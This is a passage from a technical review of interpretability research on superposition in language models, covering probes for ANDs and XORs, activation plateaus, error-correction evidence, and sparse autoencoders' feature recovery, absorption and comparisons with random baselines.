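All the networks in the table have one hidden layer, so noise could not build up from layer to layer. Braun and colleagues' two-layer network does not show how trained networks handle such noise, because it kept the residual connection that supplied the mixing term. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks share neurons in the same way, and whether training them produces anything like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

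## Signs of these constructions in language models

Without known features to check against, the evidence that language models compute in superposition is indirect.

### What a random layer makes readable

A linear probe is a read-off vector that researchers fit to labelled examples, for instance to predict whether a sentence is true. They often take high accuracy as a sign that the model represents the property. Hänni and colleagues weaken this inference by proving that a single untrained layer with random, normally distributed weights already makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable, provided few inputs are active. The width required grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of inputs.

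One can read the AND of features i and j by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights on i and j have the same sign, subtracting the outputs of those whose weights have different signs, and rescaling the result.

Suppose the weights have standard deviation 1 and only i and j are active. Among neurons whose weights for i and j have the same sign, half have two positive weights and output about 1.6 on average, while the other half output zero, so the group averages 0.80. Among neurons whose two weights have opposite signs, the weights partly cancel and the average is 0.33. The gap between the two averages is the signal. If j is absent, its weights don't affect the outputs, so their signs split the neurons at random and the two averages are equal apart from chance.

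When exactly three of 1,000 features are active, a random layer of 20,000 neurons gives each of the 499,500 pairwise ANDs with a typical error of about 0.05. But the read-off has to be scaled for the number of active features. If only two were active, the same read-off would give about 1.4 instead of 1 for the pair that is active.

Such a network uses none of these ANDs. Shi and colleagues conclude that an AND probe can succeed by detecting functions available in random activations, and that only evidence about a model's later behaviour can show that it relies on them. Hänni and colleagues give the same warning about sparse autoencoders, whose latents may also be readable without being part of the model's computation.

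### Probing for XORs

A probe's accuracy on an AND is an especially weak test of whether the model computed it, because a threshold on x + y separates true pairs from false ones before any layer is applied. XOR is harder because no threshold on a weighted sum of x and y gets more than three of the four cases right, so a linear probe on the raw features reaches at most 75% accuracy when the cases are equally common.

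Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested whether a linear probe could read XORs of features from the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. The inputs were statements about which country a city is in. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A probe on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop predicted the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, though a model has no obvious use for it.

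The dataset was small, with 3,000 statements for activations of 5,120 dimensions, and the training and test sets were not independent. A word that accompanied true statements by chance in one set tended to accompany false ones in the other. This flaw lowers scores, so it does not explain the high accuracy on XORs. But the result may not generalize. One reader trained probes on a different model, using product reviews, for the XOR of "Alice" and positive sentiment. Probes for the two separate features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached only 75%. Another reader found that XOR probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

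Some simple algebra shows why XORs are so easy to produce. The average activation for each of the four combinations of x and y can always be written as

a(x, y) = a₀ + xφ₁ + yφ₂ + xyδ,

where δ measures how far the two features fail to add up. If δ is not a combination of φ₁ and φ₂, some read-off vector gives x + y − 2xy, which is the XOR. A nonlinear network will almost never make δ exactly zero. What needs explaining is why δ is large enough for a probe to find.

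Random weights alone do not seem to explain why probes can read XORs in LLaMA. When Marks shuffled the entries of the model's weight matrices, probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe did no better than 75%. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable read-off exists in a wide enough layer, but not that a probe will find it from 2,400 training examples. Still, the result suggests that training makes XORs much easier to read.

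Readers of the post proposed that the XOR is a by-product of interference, in which the model represents "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present because the two features use the same components. Marks thought the XOR was most likely a by-product of the model computing many useful features that each correlate slightly with "Alice AND not", which a probe can add up. Another possibility is that early layers compute many combinations in advance in case later layers use them. A combination with "not" is a plausible candidate because "not" reverses the truth of a statement.

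The XOR was much less prominent in the activations than the features it combines, which favours the by-product explanations. "Not" and "Alice" dominated the first and third principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), while the XOR became visible only from about the sixth. Probe transfer also favours them for "Alice". On statements that all begin with "Alice:", truth and "truth XOR Alice" carry the same information, so a probe for truth could easily learn a mixture of the two and then fail on Bob's statements. Marks found that the probe transferred well, but transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was much worse.

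An intervention could test whether the model uses the XOR or only produces it as a by-product. Researchers would change the XOR component of an activation while keeping the readings for "Alice" and "not" fixed, then check whether the output changes more than it does after a random change of the same size. A positive result would show that the model uses one XOR, but not that it uses more such functions than it has neurons.

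### Activation plateaus

The rounding layers described earlier erase disturbances below a threshold, so if a model has a similar mechanism, small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took the activation vector of the last token after the first layer, rotated it gradually in random directions without changing its length, and measured the change in the model's predictions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

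Training produces these plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in a straight line between the activations of two unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The output of trained models stayed close to that of the first prompt, then jumped to that of the second, while the output of randomly initialised models changed almost steadily. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training.

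In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect in GPT-2 Large to the feedforward layers, which contain the neurons. Holding the outputs of those layers fixed removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, made little difference. Error correction by neurons would produce this result. However, the plateaus built up gradually over many layers, whereas in the theory a single rounding layer removes small errors completely.

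Other explanations are possible. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that GPT-2 may behave strangely on unfamiliar activations. Shinkle and Heimersheim point to research showing that classifiers stretch the space near the boundaries between categories. A language model choosing between next words might do the same, whether or not its features are in superposition. Or layers may pull each activation as a whole towards familiar patterns, without correcting individual features.

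Results on the shape of the plateaus give some support to this last possibility:

- In the smallest Qwen2 model, Janiak and colleagues found no jump between prompts with similar meanings, such as two that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust". If the model represented the two words with separate features and rounded each one, a jump would be expected here too. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger models.
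- Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by replacing the active SAE latents with others that were about equally common. These had weaker plateaus than real activations, even when the new latents overlapped with one another about as much as the originals. Rounding each feature separately should protect any sparse combination, so either the latents are not the features that GPT-2 corrects or its robustness depends on which features occur together.
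- Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models push pairs of real activations apart. Moving from one to the other crosses a barrier where the output changes quickly. Artificial activations with similar statistics usually have no barrier between them. Correcting individual features could produce such barriers, but so could attraction to whole patterns.

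### Are feature directions special?

Error correction has to remove noise without removing features, so a model should be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over many. Heimersheim and Mendel initially reported support for this, because moving one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than moving it in a random direction. They later lost confidence in the result because follow-up work showed how much it depends on the choice of random directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used an improved baseline and found that SAE directions had more or less effect than random ones, depending on the type of SAE and its L0.

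Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid this problem by comparing candidate features with mixtures of the same features. They assume that the model's response to a change v depends on

w₁|φ₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|φ₂·v|ᵖ,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are two perpendicular directions and the weights w₁ and w₂ allow for different sensitivities. They then measure how far they can push the activation in each direction, and in mixtures of the two, before the response crosses a threshold. If p = 2 and the weights are equal, only the length of the change matters, and a mixture is as effective as a single direction. For larger p, an equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long. As p grows without limit, this approaches 1.41, as if each direction had its own independent threshold.

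The table gives their average exponents for Google's Gemma-2-9B, with the extra length calculated from the formula. Contrastive directions are differences between the average activations of prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender. MELBO searches without labels for directions that strongly affect later layers.

| Directions | Average p | Extra length for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
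| Contrastive | 2.42 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The contrastive result held in five other models, and p fell towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the directions away from the candidates. The effect is consistent but small, though it may be larger for the model's true features. In a toy network that removes noise from known features in superposition, the same method gave p between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

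This is the most specific evidence of error correction so far, but it does not establish superposition. Error correction in superposition requires p above 2, because a quadratic response (p = 2) cannot favour more directions than the layer has dimensions. However, a layer with perpendicular features, each with its own threshold, would also give p above 2. Showing error correction in superposition would require finding more favoured directions than dimensions, and the experiment tested 33 contrastive directions in a model with thousands of dimensions. A high exponent also does not show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary searches for the directions with the highest p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

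### Recalling facts as computing ANDs

The number of facts language models store also suggests that they compute in superposition. GPT-2 can associate the token "Michael" with Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and many other people. It would be hard to fit all the facts it stores about them into the activation for "Michael", so it has to retrieve facts when the context requires them. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it needs something like the AND of "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport". GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its feedforward layers. If it stores more facts than that, and each needs its own AND, it must compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

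Giving each fact its own neuron would also be wasteful. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, which hold about 12,000 bits at 8 bits per weight. Specifying one pair from a million features takes only 39 bits, as calculated earlier. Many facts could therefore share a neuron, and storing more facts this way could lower the training loss.

But we can't infer the number of ANDs from the number of facts. "Jordan" on its own is evidence for basketball, and adding up the evidence from each name could give the right sport without any AND. Many athletes also share a sport, so a layer could compute "plays basketball" without making each athlete separately readable. The small network that learned to recognise famous names took a similar shortcut.

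A better test would use names for which adding the separate evidence from the first name and surname gives the wrong answer, with each first name and surname appearing in several combinations. The term δ from the XOR calculation would then measure what the model adds for a particular combination. To show that the model computes these combinations in superposition, researchers would also have to trace them to shared neurons, check that the model's answers depend on these combinations, and find more combinations than neurons.

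### Near-minimal overlap

If training arranged features for efficient computation, their directions might interfere unusually little. For m features in d dimensions, the average squared interference between two features cannot fall below

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)),

even with the best linear read-offs. Researchers have sometimes taken closeness to this minimum as a sign of efficient learned geometry. Borobia and colleagues show that it is generic. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum in all seven of their comparisons, closer than any of the 40 published matrices described earlier.

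This is because the least total squared interference in reading feature i is 1/hᵢ − 1, where hᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 called the feature's leverage. The leverages add up to d, so the average interference is lowest when they are all equal. Random directions favor no particular feature, so their leverages are nearly equal when d is large. The gap between the average interference and its minimum therefore depends only on how unequal the leverages are. For example, with four times as many features as dimensions, the average leverage is 0.25. If half the features had leverage 0.2 and half had 0.3, the average interference would be about 5.6% above the minimum.

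Training can also improve a code in ways that its closeness to the minimum interference doesn't show. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks with different losses. Those trained on the fourth power of the error were within about 0.02% of the minimum, much like random directions, but linear read-offs could handle more active features in them than in an untrained code. This advantage shrank from about 42% to 18% as the networks grew wider. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference.

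The uneven leverages in published SAEs seem to come from what the language model learned, as the earlier comparison with a randomly initialised model suggested. But a model might give more room to important features just to store them, so uneven leverages alone are not evidence of computation. That evidence would have to come from which features overlap and how the next layer handles the resulting interference, for example if the interference were concentrated where the neurons' thresholds remove it.

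## Whether sparse autoencoders recover features known to be present

The true features of a language model are unknown, so to compare an SAE's latents with known features, researchers can use artificial activations built from features they chose.

### A dictionary for the universal AND layer

In the random-subset layer with 1,000 inputs, 20,000 neurons and at most three active inputs, a single active input leaves every neuron at zero. Two active inputs produce an output of 1 in the roughly 200 neurons that read both, a pattern specific to that pair. With k active inputs, the activation vector is roughly the sum of k(k−1)/2 pair patterns. A full dictionary therefore needs one latent per pair, or 499,500 latents, with at most three active at once. For a million inputs, it needs about 5 × 10¹¹ latents, about 30,000 times the 16 million in OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4. This count is a deduction from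 the construction, not a published result.

The sum of the pair patterns also only approximates the activation vector, because a neuron that reads three active inputs outputs 2, while the three pair patterns add up to 3. With three active inputs, this affects about 20 of the 560 active neurons, and the error is about 3% of the vector's squared length. With ten active inputs and the same subsets, the error would be about 40%. The number of latents needed also depends on the construction. In the dense circuit that Newgas found, a single active input changes the neurons' outputs, so a dictionary would need latents for single inputs as well as pairs.

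A much smaller dictionary, with one latent per input and each latent adding a fixed vector, could explain only about a third of the variance, even if the three active inputs were identified perfectly.

An SAE could in principle hold the full dictionary for 1,000 inputs, because its encoder can read each AND with a weighted sum and a threshold, but training it to do so would be difficult. If the active inputs are random, each pair occurs on average once in 166,500 samples, so 500 million samples contain about 3,000 examples of each. With a million inputs, each pair would occur about once in 170 billion samples. Pairs occur far less evenly in real text, so an SAE would probably learn the common ones and miss the rest.

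Sparsity does not even single out the pairs. If exactly three inputs are active at a time, a dictionary with a latent for each of the 166 million triples reconstructs every activation perfectly, using one active latent instead of three.

### When activations determine the features

Suppose three features lie along the axes of three-dimensional space, two are active at a time, and their values vary. Every activation then lies in one of three planes, and the features are the lines where the planes meet, so they can be identified from the activations alone. If the first two features occurred only together, and the third only alone, the activations would lie on one plane and one line. Many pairs of directions in that plane would fit the activations on it equally well.

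Classical uniqueness theorems for dictionary learning generalise this example. Roughly, they require that no activation can arise from two different sets of k features, that the data include enough different combinations of features, and that the learned dictionary has the right size and reproduces every sample with at most k active entries. Random directions easily meet the first condition when k is small. The second is doubtful for real text, where many features occur together and many others never do. The theorems also describe the best possible dictionary, which an SAE may not find because its encoder is simple and gradient descent can stop at a worse solution.

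Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE with no biases or sparsity penalty and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. They prove that the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time, provided there are at least as many latents as features and no two directions have a positive overlap. If the two numbers are equal, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents.

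The overlap condition is restrictive because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can avoid positive overlaps. The theorem therefore does not cover a layer with, say, ten times as many features as dimensions.

Even an SAE with the right directions can give wrong values when several features are active. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, two features with values 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. As with the opposite pair described earlier, no method could recover the original values, because the cancellation loses that information.

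Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an SAE with more latents than features can reach zero reconstruction error without learning any of the true directions. For example, suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has three latents with directions (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Each feature activates two latents that together reconstruct it perfectly, although every latent is at least 45 degrees away from both features. An L1 penalty would favour the true directions, because they reconstruct each feature with a total activation of 1 instead of 1.41. The training objective of a TopK SAE that allows two active latents would not favour them.

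Training can also get stuck. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one latent responds to two perpendicular features and reconstructs both as their average, while a second latent never activates. The second latent could represent one of the features, but it receives no gradient while inactive. Resetting such dead latents is a common remedy, and it lowered the final loss when they tried it on activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

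### Combinations instead of components

If every input contains one shape and one colour, a dictionary can have separate latents for "blue" and "square" or a single latent for "blue square". With three shapes and three colours, a dictionary of separate latents has six, with two active on each input, and a dictionary of combined latents has nine, with one active on each input. A sparsity objective favours the combined latents if the dictionary is large enough to hold them.

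In a toy experiment, a network stored four features in two dimensions, with x₁ opposite x₂ and y₁ opposite y₂ on a perpendicular axis. Each input combined one x feature with one y feature, with independent values between 0 and 1. Almost all the SAEs trained on the stored vectors learned the diagonals, such as x₁ + y₁, instead of the four features, because the diagonals have a lower L1 penalty. For exact reconstruction, the latents' activations add up to 0.94 on average along the diagonals and 1 along the true axes. By the same calculation, the true axes would have the lower penalty if more than about 22% of inputs contained only one feature.

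Combined latents are not always sparser than separate ones. With two groups of nine features and three active in each group, separate latents need 18 entries with six active, while combined latents need 81 entries with nine active.

Extra latents can also score better than the true features when nothing is being combined. Suppose a plane contains two perpendicular features whose values are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The data are distributed the same way in every direction, so they can't be used to identify the two true axes. Reconstructing a point from the true features generally takes two active latents. A TopK SAE with 1,000 directions spaced evenly around the circle needs only one, with a squared error of less than one part in 100,000, so it is better by the usual measures.

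Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that this is a general problem with decomposing activations in isolation. Such methods are likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations instead of the features the model's computations use. In the Gaussian example, only the next layer's weights could show that the two axes matter.

### Recovery rates on synthetic data

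In an early test, researchers at the AI company Conjecture found that a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the known features of a toy dataset. Later tests with more features and more types of SAE had very uneven results.

Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on sums of 1,000 nearly perpendicular features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They tested both equally common features and features whose frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built the most realistic data, with correlated features, unequal frequencies and hierarchies in which a feature such as "dog" can occur only with its parent, "animal".

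| Test | Features / dimensions | Average active | Latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 / 768 | 10 | 16,000 | TopK and BatchTopK recover 85%; ReLU and JumpReLU 0% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 / 100 | 20 | 3,200 | TopK recovers 99.9%; BatchTopK 0.1% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 / 100 | 20 | 3,200 | TopK recovers 43%; three other types 7–9% |
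| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 / 768 | 34 | 4,096 | Best average F1 score 0.88 |

The percentages are the share of features whose direction closely matches that of a latent. Tang and colleagues required a cosine similarity above 0.95, which is stricter than the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues used for BatchTopK. The F1 score measures how well a latent's activity predicts its best-matching feature. It combines the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present with the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent activates.

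BatchTopK did as well as TopK in the first test but failed almost completely in the second. The tests differ in crowding, the number of latents per feature and other details. Nobody has varied these separately, so the results do not show which type of SAE is best.

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' data are extremely crowded. Typical interference is √(20/100), or about 0.45, and by the formula given earlier, k(λ₁ + λ₀)², reading individual features would require about 840 dimensions, while the data have only 100. An SAE's encoder therefore could not reliably identify which features were active, even with all the right directions. But the near-perfect result for TopK shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions. The other SAEs' failure in the equal-frequency version was thus due to their design or training, although they still explained about 67% of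 the variance.

When features occurred with unequal frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. In that dataset, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–60% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Missing a feature may therefore have little effect on an SAE's reconstruction error. This is a serious limitation if the feature of interest is rare.

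In the SynthSAEBench test, linear probes detected the features much better than the SAEs did, with an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A gap is unsurprising, since SAEs receive no labels and these had only one latent for every four features, but it shows that the SAEs missed information that linear probes could read.

Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time picking the direction that best fits what is still unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. A more powerful encoder can thus improve its reconstruction by using accidental overlaps between directions.

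### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two latents for tokens starting with the letter L in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one for lower case and one for upper case. This splitting is fairly harmless because the two latents together still cover the original feature.

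Absorption is harder to notice. A latent appears to represent a general feature but stays silent on particular examples, where a more specific latent takes its place. Take "starts with S" as the parent feature and the word "short" as the child. The child never occurs without the parent. Give them perpendicular directions φ₁ and φ₂ of length 1, let both features have the value 1 when present, and choose a number δ between 0 and 1. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE without biases and with these weights:

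- The parent latent has encoder φ₁ − δφ₂ and decoder φ₁.
- The child latent has encoder φ₂ and decoder φ₂ + δφ₁.

When only the parent is present, the activation vector is φ₁. The parent latent is 1 and the child latent is 0, so the reconstruction is exact. When both are present, the parent latent is 1 − δ and the child latent is 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)φ₁ + (φ₂ + δφ₁) = φ₁ + φ₂,

which is again exact. However, the sum of the two latents falls from 2 to 2 − δ. If both features are present with probability p₁₁, the average L1 penalty falls in proportion to δp₁₁. It is lowest at δ = 1, when the parent latent never activates on "short".

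In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer as δ increases, which on its own lowers the penalty. The conclusion still holds if every decoder direction has length 1. The sum of the latents is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Penalising the number of active latents also favours full absorption, since one latent replaces two.

In this idealised case, the only possible activation vectors are 0, φ₁ and φ₁ + φ₂. These are equally consistent with a parent and a child that occur together and with two features that never do, "starts with S but is not short" and "short". If the parent's value varies independently, the data contain more information, because an activation such as 0.75φ₁ + φ₂ is not a positive combination of φ₁ and φ₁ + φ₂. Even so, when Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's value in a toy model, the SAE absorbed most of it.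 The parent latent fell to 0.22 when both features had the value 1, and to zero when the parent's value was 0.75.

To look for absorption in a real model, they prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and examined its activations on that word. They compared linear probes for each letter with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published collection of SAEs. No SAE matched the probes. In one layer 3 SAE, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as active.

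Removing the "short" latent from the activation made the model much less likely to answer S. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from that latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction on "short" even though the latent that seemed to represent that direction was off, which rules out the alternative description for this example.

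Their absorption rate counts cases where the probe is right, all the main latents for the letter are off, and removing one other latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect. It misses partial absorption and cases with several absorbing latents, so it probably underestimates absorption. Absorption was present in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for Llama and Qwen models, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measurement works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by later layers the information has already moved to another token.

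Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training on the sum of the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, such as the first 1,000 latents and the first 4,000. If the parent latent is in the smallest dictionary and the child is not, turning off the parent on "short" increases the smallest dictionary's error. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, both at an L0 of 40. Gemma Scope 2, the newer collection of SAEs for Gemma 3, uses a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

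### Merging in narrow dictionaries

A dictionary with fewer latents than features leaves some features without a latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that mixing part of such a feature into the latent of a correlated feature reduces reconstruction error, though that latent then no longer represents a single feature.

In one experiment, an SAE with a single latent was trained on two perpendicular features, a parent φ₁ and a child φ₂ that appeared only with the parent. The parent appeared alone in 20% of samples and with the child in 5%. A latent pointing exactly at the parent misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the latent towards the child adds a small error when the parent is alone but removes a larger one when both are present. Ignoring biases, the best direction is about φ₁ + 0.24φ₂, which reduces the error to 0.038. The trained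 SAE learned almost this mixture, with a child component about a quarter the size of the parent's.

A stronger L1 penalty does not stop the latent from mixing the parent feature with its child, because the child never occurs without the parent and so the mixture does not make the latent active more often. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other, which has no latent of its own, and the penalty does not prevent that either. The penalty can prevent merging when the features are positively correlated but also occur separately. When the features were correlated but not strictly hierarchical, an SAE with enough latents learned them correctly.

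An SAE can mix features if its L0 is too low, even when it has enough latents. In another toy model, with 11 features active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, but one with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features.

Chanin and colleagues measured merging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and comparing the result with the same SAE trained further without them. If the old latents had contained parts of the missing features, they should shift along the directions of the new ones. At every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, the old latents shifted more along those directions than along random ones, and the effect was far stronger at 4,096 latents and below.

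Widening a dictionary therefore reduces merging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off, because their smallest nested dictionaries are very narrow. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing the weight of each nested dictionary in the loss, but they did not eliminate either problem.

### What a failed recovery implies about superposition

Absorption and merging appeared in toy models that had no superposition, with only two to four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The training objective, combined with features that depend on one another, caused both. The same cause would operate in a language model however it stores its features, so absorption and merging are not evidence for or against superposition.

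SAEs also failed on synthetic data built to be in superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the linear representation hypothesis. That is correct for their data, which satisfy the hypothesis by construction. A poor result on a language model could still arise because the SAE is inadequate, because the hypothesis does not hold for that model, or both.

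Features that are not single directions cause different failures. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent switches on across a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the rest. On artificial clusters, these SAEs did poorly on a concept that no flat boundary could separate. TopK SAEs had large errors on concepts that varied in more dimensions than the number of latents allowed to be active.

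A linear probe can help distinguish these causes. If a probe detects a feature well but no latent does, as with first letters in Gemma, the feature is linearly readable and the SAE has failed to isolate it. If the probe fails too, the model may not represent the feature linearly, or at all. But probes can test only for concepts that someone has labeled.

A successful SAE does not prove superposition either. In the Gaussian example, an SAE with 1,000 latents reconstructs two-dimensional data almost perfectly, but the data contain only two features, in perpendicular directions. The experimenter chooses the number of latents, so having more latents than dimensions cannot show that the model has more features than dimensions.

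## What sparse autoencoders find in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge a latent by the text that activates it and by how changing the latent affects the model. Many latents from SAEs trained on language models look meaningful by these standards. But some of the same evidence also appears when the language model has random weights, or when the SAE's directions are close to random.

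### Readable latents and their effects

Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model found latents for DNA sequences and legal language, among many others. In 2024 the company trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. Setting some latents to high values, a technique known as steering, changed what the model wrote. When the researchers held the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They thought that a complete list of the model's features would be orders of magnitude longer than the one they had.

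Later work has focused on releasing and testing SAEs for open models. SAEBench, now the standard benchmark, compares more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and made SAE research a lower priority.

Automated interpretability is the usual way to score how readable latents are. One language model receives passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A second model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. Shi and colleagues report in their survey that SAE latents score higher on this test than neurons or principal components.

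A readable latent may still play no part in the model's computation. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in Pythia-70M by estimating how much each latent affected the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour on the task, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. However, the explanation using latents also relied on the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

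Chess provides a test in which the properties to look for are known, because the moves determine the board position. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a model that predicts chess moves and measured how much of the board they could reconstruct from latents that each reliably indicated one property. The best SAEs scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on the same model with random weights, so the latents contained information that the model had learned to compute. But linear probes scored 0.98. On a second measure, how well single latents classify board properties, the SAEs scored 0.48 and the probes 0.98.

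### Language models with random weights

On ordinary text, random weights make much less difference to the usual scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

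The automated interpretability scores cover 100 latents from each SAE. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, these scores overlapped for the trained and random versions, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for the two versions.

Much of the explanation is probably that random layers preserve information about the input. If an activation vector x is a sparse sum of directions, then Wx is a sparse sum of transformed directions for any matrix W. An SAE can therefore find latents for single tokens, which are very easy to describe, in a model that has learned nothing. Random layers may also add sparse structure. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed data with no sparse structure through a small random network. SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input had such structure.

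The size of the SAEs may matter too. Each had 64 times as many latents as the model had dimensions. For the largest model that was about 262,000 latents, enough for about five per token in its vocabulary of about 50,000. For the smallest model it was about 33,000, fewer than one per token, and there the trained version had a clearer advantage over the random one. Anthropic had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of its one-layer model. However, Heap and colleagues saw little change in their results when they varied the number of latents for a single model, so SAE size is not the whole explanation.

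The latents of trained and random models did differ in what activated them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low. Trained models therefore contain a kind of latent that random ones lack, but a high average interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

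### Sparse autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They tested three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
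- With a frozen encoder, the weighted sum that activates each latent stays random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

In the paper's summary, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, on single-latent probing, which measures how well the best single latent predicts a concept such as a text's language or topic.

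The third comparison used RAVEL, a test of editing facts. An experimenter changes the values of some of the latents active on "Paris" to their values on "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

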